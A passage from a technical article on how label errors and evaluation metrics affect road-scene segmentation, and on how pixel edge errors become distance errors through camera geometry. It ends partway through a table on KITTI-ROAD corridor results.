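Modern pretraining does not clearly protect against this. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine backbones on satellite and aerial images with faulty labels. Two DINOv3 models, one pretrained on satellite images and one on web images, lost about the same amount of performance on eight of nine datasets. On all nine, random offsets did less harm than loose outlines, coarse labels or missing objects at the same overall label quality. These images are not road scenes, but the result fits the averaging that Kimhi and colleagues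 found.

### Roads without a sharp edge

Many roads have no exact edge to label. Grass grows over the asphalt, and the Cityscapes rules assign very small patches of grass to whatever surface they grow on, so annotators draw a smooth line somewhere within the ragged edge of the verge. A worn kerb may differ from the road only by a faint change of colour. Snow can cover the road, kerb and verge, so annotators have to guess the boundaries from tyre tracks and posts.

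Under a parked car, the tyres, the shadow and the asphalt can be equally dark. The contact line, where the car meets the ground, runs through this dark strip, and estimating the car's distance from a single camera depends on that line. In Cityscapes, annotators can mark an area as void when it is too hidden to identify.

Annotators disagree more on night-time images. In *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020), two annotators gave different labels to 9.8% of the pixels, compared with 4% on Cityscapes. Another 7.36% of the dataset was judged too difficult by annotators, and those pixels were excluded from training and scoring. *MUSES* (Brödermann, 2024) describes a more laborious approach for bad conditions, in which annotators revised their first labels using neighbouring frames and a recording of the same place in normal conditions. Pixels whose class changed between the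 two rounds, or stayed unknown, were marked "difficult". The work took 4.6 hours per image.

Networks mislabel far more than a few edge pixels in bad weather and low light. In *IDD-AW*, Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023) tested a network that was trained on Cityscapes and scored an mIoU of 83% there. On Indian roads in rain, fog, low light and snow, it scored 42–46%. The unfamiliar streets explain part of the drop, but a network trained on Indian roads in clear daylight also fell, from 73% to 50–55% in rain, fog and low light and to 33% in snow. Training on bad-weather images raised the score in snow to 53%. Adding a near-infrared camera raised the score in rain from 62% to 66% but did not improve it in snow. These scores do not separate misplaced edges from mislabelled regions, but a drop of 30 points or more almost certainly includes many of both.

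### Remedies and what they gain

One remedy is to train with a loss that rewards precise edges. Acuna, Kar and Fidler (2019), in *Devil is in the Edges*, trained a network to predict boundaries this way. At each labelled edge pixel, their loss compares the network's edge scores at five points on a short line across the edge and rewards a peak at the labelled point. A second step moves the labelled line towards strong predicted edges nearby, with a penalty that keeps it close to where the annotator drew it. On a test set with redrawn labels, average precision for boundaries was 62.6%, compared with 43.7% for the original network. However, a retrained version of the original network reached 58.0%, and moving the labels contributed only about 0.3 points.

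Kimhi and colleagues instead checked the predictions on both sides of each labelled outline. If the network detects the object on both sides, the outline probably lies inside the object's true edge. Training with this check raised Boundary AP from 14.6 to 15.4 on artificially damaged labels, and from 16.9 to 17.3 on ordinary human ones.

Refinement methods correct the edges after segmentation. SegFix, by Yuan and colleagues, finds pixels near a boundary, predicts the direction to the interior of their region and copies the label from there. When the team took the directions from the true labels instead, the mIoU of the HRNet network rose from 81.1% to 84.1% and a boundary F-score rose from 62.4% to 73.8%. Those scores are close to the best the method could do, since in use it has to predict the directions. It also copies the wrong label if the interior is wrong, so it cannot restore a missed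 pedestrian. Other methods use finer image features to reclassify only the uncertain points, where the leading classes are nearly tied.

Mask classification, the approach Mask2Former uses, reduces boundary errors but assigns the wrong class to more regions. With large backbones, it now scores well above older networks. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) lists a Cityscapes mIoU of 86.7% for DINOv3 with a Mask2Former decoder and 87.0% for InternImage-H, another large backbone. PSPNet, from 2017, scored 79.6%.

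The DINOv3 result is higher than the 84.6% that Cordts and colleagues obtained from true labels reduced to 16-pixel blocks, so its decoder must recover detail finer than a patch. The decoder includes an adapter for this purpose, and the backbone can also process enlarged images, in which each patch covers less of the scene. It is unclear how much of the gain over PSPNet comes from better edges, because mIoU does not score edges separately.

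### The floor under a measured edge error

Even a perfect network would show errors at boundaries, because the labels are inexact. Suppose each annotator's line scatters around the true edge with a standard deviation of s pixels, independently of other annotators. The difference between two annotators' lines then has a standard deviation of √2 × s, while the difference between a perfect network's line and either annotator's has a standard deviation of s. If annotators typically differ by 2 pixels, a perfect network would show an error of about 1.4 pixels. A further drop in measured error below that level need not mean the predicted edge is more accurate.

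By 2018, networks were approaching human agreement on outlines. In a comparison that year by Kirillov and colleagues, matched regions on Cityscapes overlapped with the labels by 80.9% for a combination of leading networks and by 84.1% for a second annotator. The gap was wider for finding and naming the regions, where the networks scored 74.4% and the annotator 82.0%. They caution that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit. A network trained on one team's labels can learn that team's habits and match the labels better than a second person would.

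Kimhi and colleagues observed this effect when they trained one network on the original labels of a photo dataset and another on more careful labels of the same photos. The first network scored higher than the second when graded against the original labels (29.8 versus 28.3) but slightly lower when graded against the careful ones (30.5 versus 30.9).

Disagreement between annotators also doesn't measure the mistakes they share. If every annotator draws a snow-covered kerb 3 pixels too far out, their labels agree perfectly, and a network that learns the same offset has a measured error of zero there.

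## How pixel scores and boundary scores weigh the same error

Suppose a network finds a square object s pixels wide but draws it e pixels too small on every side. The overlap is (s − 2e)² pixels and the union is s², so

IoU = (1 − 2e/s)²

If the network misplaces the outlines of two squares by the same 10 pixels (e = 10), a square 1,000 pixels wide scores 0.96 and a square 50 pixels wide scores 0.36.

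Roads cover many pixels, so a small error along the edge changes pixel scores little. In a 2048 by 1024 image with 700,000 road pixels, a network that places a 1,000-pixel stretch of the road's edge 5 pixels too far out gets 5,000 pixels wrong. Pixel accuracy falls by 0.24 percentage points and road IoU by about 0.7 (700,000/705,000 = 99.3%). Researchers have proposed many scores that penalize such an error more heavily, but the penalties vary greatly.

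### Why large regions hide edge errors

If an outline of length L is off by e pixels, about e × L pixels are wrong, and IoU falls by roughly e × L / A, where A is the region's area. Doubling an object's width and height doubles L but quadruples A, so the same misplacement lowers IoU by about half as much.

In their paper on Boundary IoU, Cheng and colleagues point out that applying this discount means assuming that people also outline larger objects less exactly. They cite an earlier study in which two people's outlines of the same object seldom lay more than 1% of the image diagonal apart, whatever the object's size. They also compared two annotators' independent outlines of a fridge and a wing in LVIS, a dataset of everyday photos. The fridge had more than 100 times the area of the wing. At the same magnification, the annotators' lines differed by a similar amount on both objects, but the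 two outlines had an IoU of 0.97 for the fridge and only 0.81 for the wing.

The pixel score of a long, thin object depends more on its width than on its area. A pole 6 pixels wide and 300 tall covers as many pixels as a square about 42 pixels wide. If both are drawn one pixel too small on every side, the square scores 91% and the pole scores 66%.

### Common classes and the direction of an error

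Pixel accuracy also favours common classes. In the PASCAL VOC photo datasets, for example, background covers 70–75% of all pixels (Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin, 2013, *What is a good evaluation measure for semantic segmentation?*).

According to Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition tried two remedies. In 2007 they averaged recall over the classes, but recall does not count a class's false positives. Csurka and colleagues explain that a network could stop predicting background altogether, which would raise the recall of every object class and lower only the recall for background. In 2008 the organisers switched to mIoU, which also counts false positives.

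The switch also changed how the score treats the direction of an edge error. Suppose the pavement beside the 700,000-pixel road covers 100,000 pixels, and the network gives a strip of 5,000 pixels to the wrong side:

| | Road recall | Pavement recall | Road IoU | Pavement IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb too far out (pavement labelled as road) | 100% | 95.0% | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Kerb too far in (road labelled as pavement) | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.2% |

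Mean recall penalises placing the kerb too far out about seven times as heavily as placing it too far in. The first error is also the more dangerous one for a car, but it gets the heavier penalty only because the pavement is smaller than the road. If the pavement were larger, the weighting would reverse. IoU penalises both errors almost equally. *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024) lists IoU's failure to distinguish the significance of a false positive from that of a miss among its main drawbacks, along with its failure to measure boundary accuracy.

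IoU does not depend on where the wrong pixels lie. Cho (2021), in *Weighted Intersection over Union (wIoU)*, made three test images with the same number of wrong pixels in different places. All three had an IoU of 0.972, but their scores for edges alone were 0.584, 0.936 and 0.860.

### Scores that look only near the edge

The notation of Cheng and colleagues can express three common edge scores. G is the set of pixels that truly belong to a class or object, and P is the set the network assigned to it. G₁ and P₁ are the contours of these sets, and G_d and P_d are the bands of pixels within d pixels of each contour.

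Trimap IoU = |G_d ∩ G ∩ P| / |G_d ∩ (G ∪ P)|

Boundary F-measure = 2pr / (p + r), with p = |P₁ ∩ G_d| / |P₁| and r = |G₁ ∩ P_d| / |G₁|

Boundary IoU = |(G_d ∩ G) ∩ (P_d ∩ P)| / |(G_d ∩ G) ∪ (P_d ∩ P)|

Trimap IoU is ordinary IoU computed only within a band around the true contour. The boundary F-measure combines the share of the predicted contour that lies near the true contour (p) with the share of the true contour that lies near the predicted contour (r). Boundary IoU is the IoU between two strips d pixels wide, one just inside the true contour and one just inside the predicted contour.

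If the network misplaces a long, straight kerb by e pixels, with e smaller than the band's half-width d, trimap IoU along the kerb is d/(d + e) when the predicted road is too wide and 1 − e/d when it is too narrow. As the error grows, the score for a road that is too narrow falls to zero, but for one that is too wide it never falls below one half, because wrong pixels outside the band do not count. Trimap IoU is therefore a poor choice for road edges, where predicting too much road is more dangerous than predicting too little.

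The F-measure is 1 for any error up to the tolerance d and 0 beyond it. Fernandez-Moral, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *A new metric for evaluating semantic segmentation*, showed this jump by removing layers of pixels from the true outline of a pedestrian in Cityscapes. From one example to the next, IoU fell from 0.86 to 0.64 and the boundary F-measure fell from 0.99 to 0. The tolerance allows for differences that two careful annotators would also show, but on an object hardly larger than d it allows almost any error.

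Boundary IoU along the straight kerb is (d − e)/(d + e) whether the predicted road is too wide or too narrow, so it falls steadily as the error e grows. However, it can miss errors in the interior. If the truth is a solid disc and the network predicts only a ring d pixels thick along its rim, Boundary IoU is perfect. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend taking the lower of Boundary IoU and ordinary IoU. In their experiments, Boundary IoU was lower or equal 99.9% of the time.

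The Boundary IoU paper compared the two scores by adding controlled errors to ground-truth masks from the LVIS dataset. The errors included enlarging, shrinking and shifting the masks, moving the corners of their outlines at random, simplifying the outlines and punching holes. Each type of error was tested at different severities and object sizes. When the error stayed the same size in pixels, ordinary IoU rose with object size. Boundary IoU matched ordinary IoU on small objects, where the band of pixels it compares along the outline fills the whole mask, and stayed nearly flat on large ones. Between two outlines of the same object, Boundary IoU was 0.87 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing.

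The paper acknowledges that artificial damage may not resemble the errors networks make, but its tests on Cityscapes support the same conclusion. When the team reduced the true masks of cars, people and other countable objects to 28 by 28 cells and enlarged them again, large objects still scored 91.4 out of 100 on the ordinary mask score, but 55.9 on Boundary AP. Small objects scored 98.4 on both.

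The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Among real networks on Cityscapes, BMask R-CNN had the best ordinary mask score, 36.2 against 35.9 for PointRend, but PointRend led on Boundary AP, 16.7 to 15.7. Both scores cover only countable objects, so neither includes the road. In a test that included roads and pavements, the true label maps were shrunk eightfold and then enlarged again. The average IoU of matched regions was then 77.8%, while their average boundary IoU was 58.6%.

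A low Boundary IoU does not prove that edges are the problem, because an object the network misses completely scores zero on both Boundary IoU and ordinary IoU. Bernhard and colleagues stress that Boundary IoU measures overall segmentation quality, whereas their own scheme counts boundary errors only where the network found the transition between two classes.

### The width of the band decides the score

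All three edge scores depend on d, and papers usually set d as a percentage of the image diagonal. The diagonal of a 2048 by 1024 image is about 2,290 pixels. These are the scores along a straight kerb:

| Band width d | Boundary IoU, kerb off by 5 pixels | Boundary IoU, kerb off by 10 pixels | F-measure, off by 5 | F-measure, off by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 pixels (2%) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
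| 11 pixels (0.5%) | 0.38 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 pixels (0.25%) | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same 5-pixel error therefore looks mild or nearly total, depending on the band width. Cheng and colleagues use 2% on the everyday photos of LVIS and COCO, about 15 pixels, and 0.5% on Cityscapes. They say they kept the distance in pixels the same, although 0.5% on Cityscapes is closer to 11 pixels. The 0.25% width comes from Bernhard and colleagues, who use it to sort Cityscapes errors into categories. A Boundary IoU score is close to meaningless without its band width, and applying the 2% setting to a large street image inflates the score.

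Cheng and colleagues chose the 2% width by scoring one expert's outlines against another's. At that width, the median Boundary IoU was above 0.9. Along a straight edge with d = 15, a score of 0.9 means an offset of about 0.8 pixels. They advise keeping d large enough that ordinary disagreement between annotators doesn't lower the score much, and reducing d as networks improve.

Trimap IoU has a similar problem. Csurka and colleagues note that a narrow band leaves out most of the object and its background, while a wide one makes the score an ordinary pixel score again. Plotting the score against band width avoids having to choose one width but makes it harder to tell which method is better. For the F-measure, they set the tolerance at 0.75% of the image diagonal, which would be 17 pixels on Cityscapes. Even so, the F-measure showed differences that IoU did not. Two of their example segmentations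 had IoUs of 78.6% and 78.9% but F-measures of 19.7% and 48.7%.

### Weights and distances

Other scores use no band at all, or soften its edge. Cho's weighted IoU gives each pixel the weight

W = exp(−α × D / D_max)

Here D is the pixel's distance from the border of its true region, D_max is the largest such distance in that region, and α sets how much the border counts. With α near zero, the score is ordinary IoU. With α = 100, only pixels at the true border matter, and two of Cho's three test images score a perfect 1.000 even though they contain wrong pixels. At α = 1, the three images score 0.978, 0.984 and 0.965, a small spread given that their errors are in such different places.

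Fernandez-Moral and colleagues wanted one number for ranking networks. Their Boundary Jaccard checks each contour pixel against the other region, with a penalty that grows gradually up to a tolerance. A prediction that is too large automatically passes half of the check because it contains the true contour. In their pedestrian example, an enlarged outline with an IoU of only 0.30 still scored 0.48. They argue that drawing an object too large is better than missing it. That is reasonable for a pedestrian, but a road drawn too large includes pavement or verge.

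They also ranked the test images of Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated driving scenes, by how well one network had segmented them. The rankings by IoU and by boundary F-measure had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 means identical order, so the images with the highest IoU often did not have the most accurate boundaries.

A more direct approach is to measure how far apart the contours are. The mean contour distance averages, over all contour pixels, the distance to the nearest point of the other contour. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest of these distances instead:

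H = max( max over g in G₁ of dist(g, P₁), max over p in P₁ of dist(p, G₁) )

The mean distance and the Hausdorff distance between contours are both measured in pixels and need no band around the boundary. For a kerb that is uniformly 5 pixels off, both equal 5. Csurka and colleagues decided against the mean distance because it depends on the size of the image. A single stray pixel in the middle of the road can raise the Hausdorff distance to several hundred pixels. Neither distance has a value for an object the network misses entirely, because there is no predicted contour to measure from.

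### Scores for single images and for the worst ones

Benchmarks usually pool their test images, so objects that fill many pixels dominate the score of their class. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the side mirror of one Cityscapes car covers about 2,000 pixels, while the whole of a more distant car covers about 1,000. Mislabelling the mirror therefore lowers the pooled score more than missing the distant car.

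They instead compute IoU separately for each class in each image, average over the images that contain the class, and then average over classes. Where the labels separate individual objects, they also estimate an IoU for each object. The network's output does not link false positives to particular objects, so they divide the false positives among the objects in proportion to size. On Cityscapes, the per-object scores are within about a point of the per-image scores.

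A worst-case version keeps only the lowest-scoring 5% of images for each class. These are some of the Cityscapes results, in percent:

| Network | Pixel accuracy | Pooled mIoU | Per-image mIoU | Worst 5% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt | 96.6 | 81.8 | 71.2 | 19.5 |
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 | 96.4 | 80.9 | 70.2 | 17.1 |
| SegFormer with MiT-B4 | 96.6 | 80.8 | 70.7 | 20.0 |
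| DeepLabV3+ with MobileNetV2 | 95.8 | 75.4 | 66.8 | 15.4 |

A network with pixel accuracy above 96% can therefore score below 20% on the images where it does worst. Not all low scores indicate danger, since a class that appears in an image only as a few distant pixels scores zero if the network misses them. Wang and colleagues name small objects and difficult lighting among the causes of low scores.

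Across 15 networks, the finer per-image mIoU gave nearly the same ranking as pooled mIoU. But it can show improvements that pooled mIoU does not. Training DeepLabV3+ with a loss designed for per-image mIoU raised that score from 67.6% to 70.5%, while pooled mIoU stayed at about 80.7%.

Giving small objects more weight may not suit driving. On Cityscapes, the UNet network had trouble with trucks close to the camera. Its pooled IoU for trucks was 65.6%, compared with 81.5% for DeepLabV3, but their per-image scores were almost equal, at 53.0% and 53.9%. A nearby truck fills many pixels, so it counts for more in the pooled score, and it is often the one the car has to react to first.

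Scores computed per image also need a rule for phantom objects, such as a few pixels labeled as a car in an image without cars. Csurka and colleagues give the car class a zero for that image. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a real car matters more, so they leave the car class out for that image and count the mislabeled pixels only as errors for their true class. Switching from the first rule to the second raises DeepLabV3+'s score on Cityscapes from 56.1% to 70.2%. Neither rule distinguishes a few stray pixels from a phantom large enough to make a vehicle brake.

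On 50 night-time street images, UPerNet with ConvNeXt, trained on Cityscapes, oddly had a higher per-image mIoU (49.6%) than pooled mIoU (42.1%). Its pixel accuracy was 82.7%, and its score on the worst 5% of images was 11.9%. Leaving phantoms out probably also helps explain why the per-image mIoU was higher than the pooled one.

### A misplaced kerb and a missed box

The scores can now be compared on two errors. Take the road of 700,000 pixels again and let its outline be 4,000 pixels long. In one image, the network draws 1,000 pixels of kerb 5 pixels too far out. In another, all the edges are right, but the network labels a box of 30 by 30 pixels in the middle of the road as road, about 300 pixels from the nearest edge. The calculation ignores corners and gives the scores for the road class, apart from pixel accuracy:

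| Score | Misplaced kerb | Missed box |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| IoU | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Trimap IoU, d = 11 | 89.8% | 98.2% |
| Boundary F-measure, d = 11 | 100% | 98.5% |
| Boundary IoU, d = 46 | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| Boundary IoU, d = 11 | 79.6% | 96.3% |
| Boundary IoU, d = 6 | 65.5% | 96.6% |
| Mean contour distance | 1.3 pixels | 4.4 pixels |
| Hausdorff distance | 5 pixels | about 300 pixels |

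The kerb error is more than five times as bad as the box error by pixel accuracy and IoU, because it has 5,000 wrong pixels and the box error has 900. Weighted IoU widens the gap because it gives wrong kerb pixels more weight. With α = 1 and a pavement 200 pixels wide, the average weight is 0.97 for a wrong kerb pixel and 0.71 for a wrong box pixel, so the kerb error counts about seven and a half times as much.

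Boundary IoU ranks the two errors differently depending on the width of the band. At 46 pixels, missing the box scores slightly worse than the kerb error, but at 6 pixels the kerb error scores ten times worse. The 900 wrong pixels in the box do not enter the formula, because they lie far from any predicted contour and outside the true road. The road class loses points because the correctly labelled asphalt around the box is in the true road's band but not in the predicted road's band. The Boundary Jaccard counts that asphalt as correct, and missing the box does not lower the road class's score.

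Of the scores here, only the Hausdorff distance is drastically worse for the missed box. But its value is just the distance from the nearest predicted road edge to the far side of the box. If the same box stood 20 pixels from the kerb, the value would be only about 50, and one mislabelled pixel in the middle of the road would score far worse than the box.

Giving obstacles their own class makes the missed box easier to detect, provided that the score does not pool pixels across images. Suppose 100 test images contain a total of 900,000 obstacle pixels, and the network labels every obstacle correctly except the box. The pooled IoU for obstacles is 99.9%. The per-image average is 99%, and the average over the worst 5% of images is 80%, because one of the five scores zero. The worst 1% is just the image with the missed box, so its score is 0%. The kerb error barely shows even in per-image and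 worst-case scores, because the road's IoU in the affected image is still 99.3%. These scores are therefore useful for finding missed objects, and a contour score with a narrow band for finding misplaced kerbs.

All these scores compare two label images without accounting for the vehicle's path. Every number in the table stays the same if the box moves from the car's own lane to a closed lane on the other side, at the same distance from the nearest road edge. The kerb's numbers are the same whether the car is about to pull in beside it or is driving on the far side of the road. They also stay the same if the 5-pixel error moves from the bottom of the image to just below the horizon, where each pixel covers far more ground.

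## What an edge error in pixels means in metres

Near the bottom of a driving image, one row of pixels covers a few centimetres of road. Just below the horizon it can cover several metres. Suppose a camera sits h metres above a flat road and looks straight ahead. Its focal length, which describes how strongly the lens magnifies, is f pixels. A line of sight that meets the road Z metres ahead drops by h over that distance, and inside the camera the same line drops by v pixels over f pixels. The two triangles have the same shape, so a road point Z metres ahead and X metres to the side appears v rows below the horizon and u columns from the centre, where

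v = f h / Z and u = f X / Z

Software that knows f and h can turn this round to find the point on the ground:

Z = f h / v and X = u Z / f

If the network places an edge one row too high or too low, Z changes by about Z² / (f h). An error of one column changes X by Z / f. The range error therefore grows with the square of the distance, while the sideways error grows in proportion to the distance. In the early 2000s, Stein, Mano and Shashua used this geometry in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* to derive limits on how accurately an adaptive cruise control with one camera could measure distance.

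### One row and one column at four distances

This example uses a camera with focal length f = 2262 pixels and height h = 1.2 metres, close to the values for the Cityscapes camera. A calibration file posted in bl0up's GitHub thread *Training on a different dataset* (2019) lists focal lengths of 2262.5 pixels horizontally and 2265.3 vertically, and a height of 1.22 metres.

| Distance | Rows below the horizon | One row | One column | Four rows | Four columns |
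|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 271 | 4 cm | 0.4 cm | 15 cm | 2 cm |
| 20 m | 136 | 15 cm | 0.9 cm | 59 cm | 4 cm |
| 50 m | 54 | 92 cm | 2.2 cm | 3.7 m | 9 cm |
| 100 m | 27 | 3.7 m | 4.4 cm | 15 m | 18 cm |

With the exact Cityscapes values, one row at 50 metres comes to 90 centimetres instead of 92. The file also lists a camera tilt of 0.038 radians, or 2.2 degrees, which moves the horizon about 86 rows away from the image centre. Counting rows from the horizon rather than from the centre corrects for nearly all of the tilt's effect. *CHARM3R* (2025) gives the full formula, including the tilt.

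The last two columns of the table apply to a network whose output grid is four times coarser than the image. Snapping an edge to that grid can shift it by up to two image rows, which changes its estimated distance by about 1.8 metres when the edge is 50 metres away.

The figures are approximations for small errors. The true range error is larger when the line is drawn too high, which makes an obstacle seem farther away than it is. At 50 metres, a line four rows too high gives a distance of 54.0 metres, and one four rows too low gives 46.6 metres.

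### Edges across the path and edges along it

The range error from one row is Z / h times the sideways error from one column, whatever the focal length. That makes it 17 times as large at 20 metres and 42 times as large at 50 metres. The error in metres therefore depends heavily on the direction in which the edge runs.

A kerb at the end of a T-junction crosses the image horizontally, as does the line where a car ahead meets the road. If the network misplaces either one vertically, the whole error is in the estimated distance. A kerb parallel to the vehicle's path runs towards the vanishing point, and an error there mostly changes its estimated sideways position. This kerb slants across the image. With the camera 1.2 metres high, a kerb 3 metres to the side moves 2.5 columns outwards for every row down, so an error of one pixel at right angles to that line shifts it sideways by about 2.7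 columns.

Here is what the 5-pixel error of the previous section means for both kinds of edge:

| Edge, misplaced by 5 pixels | At 20 m | At 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb or contact line across the path, drawn too high | 77 cm too far away | 5.1 m too far away |
| Kerb 3 m to the side, parallel to the path | 12 cm sideways | 30 cm sideways |

Two such edges of equal length in the image lose about the same number of pixels, so their pixel scores are nearly the same. The sideways errors still matter where the planner allows only a few decimetres. The 5-metre error at 50 metres is less alarming than it looks, because the same 5 pixels amount to only 77 centimetres at 20 metres. The larger error affects when the car begins braking and makes the obstacle's estimated speed unsteady, but a car that keeps measuring has time to correct it.

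*Road Curb Detection and Localization with Monocular Forward-view Vehicle Camera* (2020) used a single fisheye camera to measure the distance to real kerbs, and also found that the average error and its spread increased with distance. The error was larger when measured against LiDAR than against labels drawn on the camera images. Those labels pass through the same camera geometry as the prediction, so comparing the two cannot reveal an error in that geometry.

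Neural networks that estimate distance from a single image can also depend on the contact line. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into street images to find out which cues a network called MonoDepth used. When they moved a car up the image, toward the horizon, without shrinking it, the network correctly placed it farther away. When they shrank the car but kept its contact point in place, the estimated distance did not change. MonoDepth also needed a strong edge where the object met the ground. When they pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, its depth map showed flat road in their place. Later networks may use other cues, but for MonoDepth a boundary error such as a blurred contact line could lead to a missed obstacle.

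### When a tilted camera outweighs the network

All of these distances depend on knowing where the horizon is. If the camera tilts by an angle a, every road point shifts by about f × tan(a) rows. For the example camera, a tilt of 0.1 degrees shifts road points by 3.9 rows, which is more than a two-pixel improvement in edge accuracy would gain. If the tilt is not corrected, even a perfectly segmented contact line at 50 metres would give a distance of about 54 or 47 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

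The same tilt causes less sideways error. A kerb 3 metres to the side appears to shift by about 9 centimetres at 20 metres ahead and 22 centimetres at 50 metres, so parallel kerbs seem to spread apart or close in. Szulc and Iwanowski (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*, derived the same square law for a misplaced horizon in traffic-monitoring cameras. In a simulation with flat ground and an ideal lens, they shifted the calibration reference points by up to 3 pixels, then fitted a correction to the errors at three known positions. On separate test paths, the median reduction in distance error was about 90%, though the correction did not help in 7% of cases. They suggest that many practical systems may gain more from better calibration than from a more complex model.

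A tenth of a degree is a small tilt for a moving car. *A Generic Vehicle to Sensor Calibration Framework* (2025) notes that a change in load can alter the vehicle's orientation to the ground. If luggage lowers the rear axle of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase by one centimetre, the camera points 0.2 degrees higher, and a person 50 metres away seems to be 43 metres away. Braking tips the nose down instead, so road points move up in the image and the obstacle the car is braking for seems farther away than it is.

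In the KITTI driving images that van Dijk and de Croon used, the true horizon moved up or down by as much as about 10 rows. They equate 30 rows with 2–3 degrees of tilt, so 10 rows is about 0.7 to 1 degree. MonoDepth only partly corrected for this tilt, and the horizon in its depth maps moved about 60% as far as the true horizon.

Road slope has the same effect as tilt. In *TerrainForge*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the flat-road assumption with LiDAR ground heights from recorded drives and found an error of 0.45 degrees. They had selected those stretches of road for their shape, so an average road is probably flatter. If the road ahead tilted by 0.45 degrees relative to the car, the contact line would move by 18 rows, and an obstacle 50 metres away would seem to be at 74 or 38 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Estimating the road profile from the vehicle's changes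 in altitude reduced the error to 0.14 degrees, which would still move the line by more than 5 rows.

Engineers have several ways to correct the horizon or avoid relying on it. *Monocular Localization with Semantics Map for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) computes the camera's rotation from motion sensors and corrects each frame. In one case, it compensates for 1.9 degrees of pitch. On the example camera, that much pitch shifts the image by 75 rows, enough to lift a road point 50 metres away above the assumed horizon, where the formula gives no distance.

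In a patent application for Mobileye, *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007) attributed range errors mainly to mislocating the vehicle's bottom edge or the horizon, and to roads that are not flat. They proposed estimating the physical width W of the car ahead over many frames, then computing its distance Z = f W / w, where w is its width in the current image and f is the focal length in pixels. A car 1.8 metres wide spans 81 pixels at 50 metres, and a one-pixel error in that width shifts the distance by about 0.6 metres. The formula does not use the horizon, so the distance estimate changes little when the car carrying the camera suddenly pitches forward.

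A second camera also removes the need for the horizon, but the error still grows with the square of the distance, as *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) points out. The error per pixel of mismatch between the two images is Z² / (f B), where Z is the distance to the object, f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With the cameras 21 centimetres apart, as in the Cityscapes file, a one-pixel mismatch causes an error of 5.3 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Stereo software therefore has to match the images to a fraction of a pixel.

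Networks that build a map from camera images can be very sensitive to calibration. *MapLightning* (2026) tested this by adding random noise to the stated positions and angles of the cameras. A method that projects image features onto the ground fell from 26.7 to 12.8 points on the nuScenes dataset under the strongest noise in the angles, and to 7.5 under the strongest noise in the positions. MapLightning stayed at 35.3 points because it does not use those values. But the tests did not change the images. If a knock moved a real camera, the images would change, and a network that had learned one fixed camera position would probably also make errors.

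### Why an image score favours the road nearest the car

By the same formulas, a square metre of road Z metres ahead covers about f² h / Z³ pixels, so an image score gives much more weight to nearby road. For the example camera, a square metre covers 6,140 pixels at 10 metres and 49 at 50 metres. On a straight lane visible from 6 to 46 metres ahead, the part nearer than 20 metres contains 93% of the pixels. The part beyond 30 metres makes up 40% of the lane's length but only about 2% of its pixels, so a network could get all of it wrong and lose very few points.

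Fritsch, Kühnl and Geiger (2013), in *A New Performance Measure and Evaluation Benchmark for Road Detection Algorithms*, measured how this bias affects a comparison of methods. Their benchmark, KITTI-ROAD, has about 600 frames from five days of driving in and around a city, at least 20 metres apart and mostly with little traffic. People marked the road area in each frame, and also the ego lane on two-way roads with lane markings. They first drew the labels in the camera image, then refined them in a bird's-eye view, because at long range a plausible road width and an implausible one differ by only a couple of pixels.

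Fritsch and colleagues made the bird's-eye view by fitting a plane to each frame's LiDAR points and projecting the image onto it. The map covers 10 metres to either side and 6 to 46 metres ahead, in cells of 5 centimetres, so every square metre has 400 cells regardless of its distance.

They also included a baseline that never looked at the test image. It averaged the labels of all the training images and used the result as its prediction for every scene. Its competitor for the ego lane was SPRAY, a real detector that learned from visual features and the layout of the scene. These are the results for the ego lane, in percent:

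| | Baseline | SPRAY |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy in the image | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| F-measure in the image | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Accuracy in bird's-eye view | 92.5 | 95.4 |
| F-measure in bird's-eye view | 74.4 | 83.9 |

In the camera image, the method that ignored the image scored slightly higher than SPRAY on both measures. The lane directly in front of a car looks much the same in every picture and makes up most of the pixels. In the view from above, SPRAY led by 9.5 points on the F-measure.

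Accuracy remained a weak score even in the view from above, where SPRAY led by only 2.9 points. The published rates imply that the ego lane fills about 14% of the cells, so a map with no lane would be 86% accurate. The F-measure doesn't count correctly labelled empty cells, so it separates the two methods better.

The change of view mattered less for the road as a whole. SPRAY had a higher F-measure than the baseline in both views, and its lead grew from 10.7 to 16.2 points.

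### Testing a driving corridor

Fritsch and colleagues considered even the bird's-eye F-measure only a rough guide, since it does not show whether a car could follow the detected lane. They therefore added a test in which a simple model of a car drives over the network's lane map at 10 metres per second.

Every 0.3 seconds, or 3 metres, the program tries five steering angles, one straight ahead and two to each side. Each choice adds a piece to a corridor 2.2 metres wide, about the width of a car with a safety margin. The program adds up the network's confidence values under each corridor, keeps the five corridors with the highest totals and extends them again. It stops at the end of the map, or when the network has detected lane on less than half of the newest piece. It then compares the corridor that has the highest total with the labelled lane.

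A corridor counts as a hit at 20, 30 or 40 metres if at least 2.0 of its 2.2 metres lie within the true lane all the way to that distance. Precision is the share of the corridor's area up to that distance that lies within the true lane. Again in percent:

| Distance | Hit rate, baseline | Hit rate, SPRAY | Precision, baseline | Precision, SPRAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 84.0 | 83.0 | 93.9 | 97.9 |
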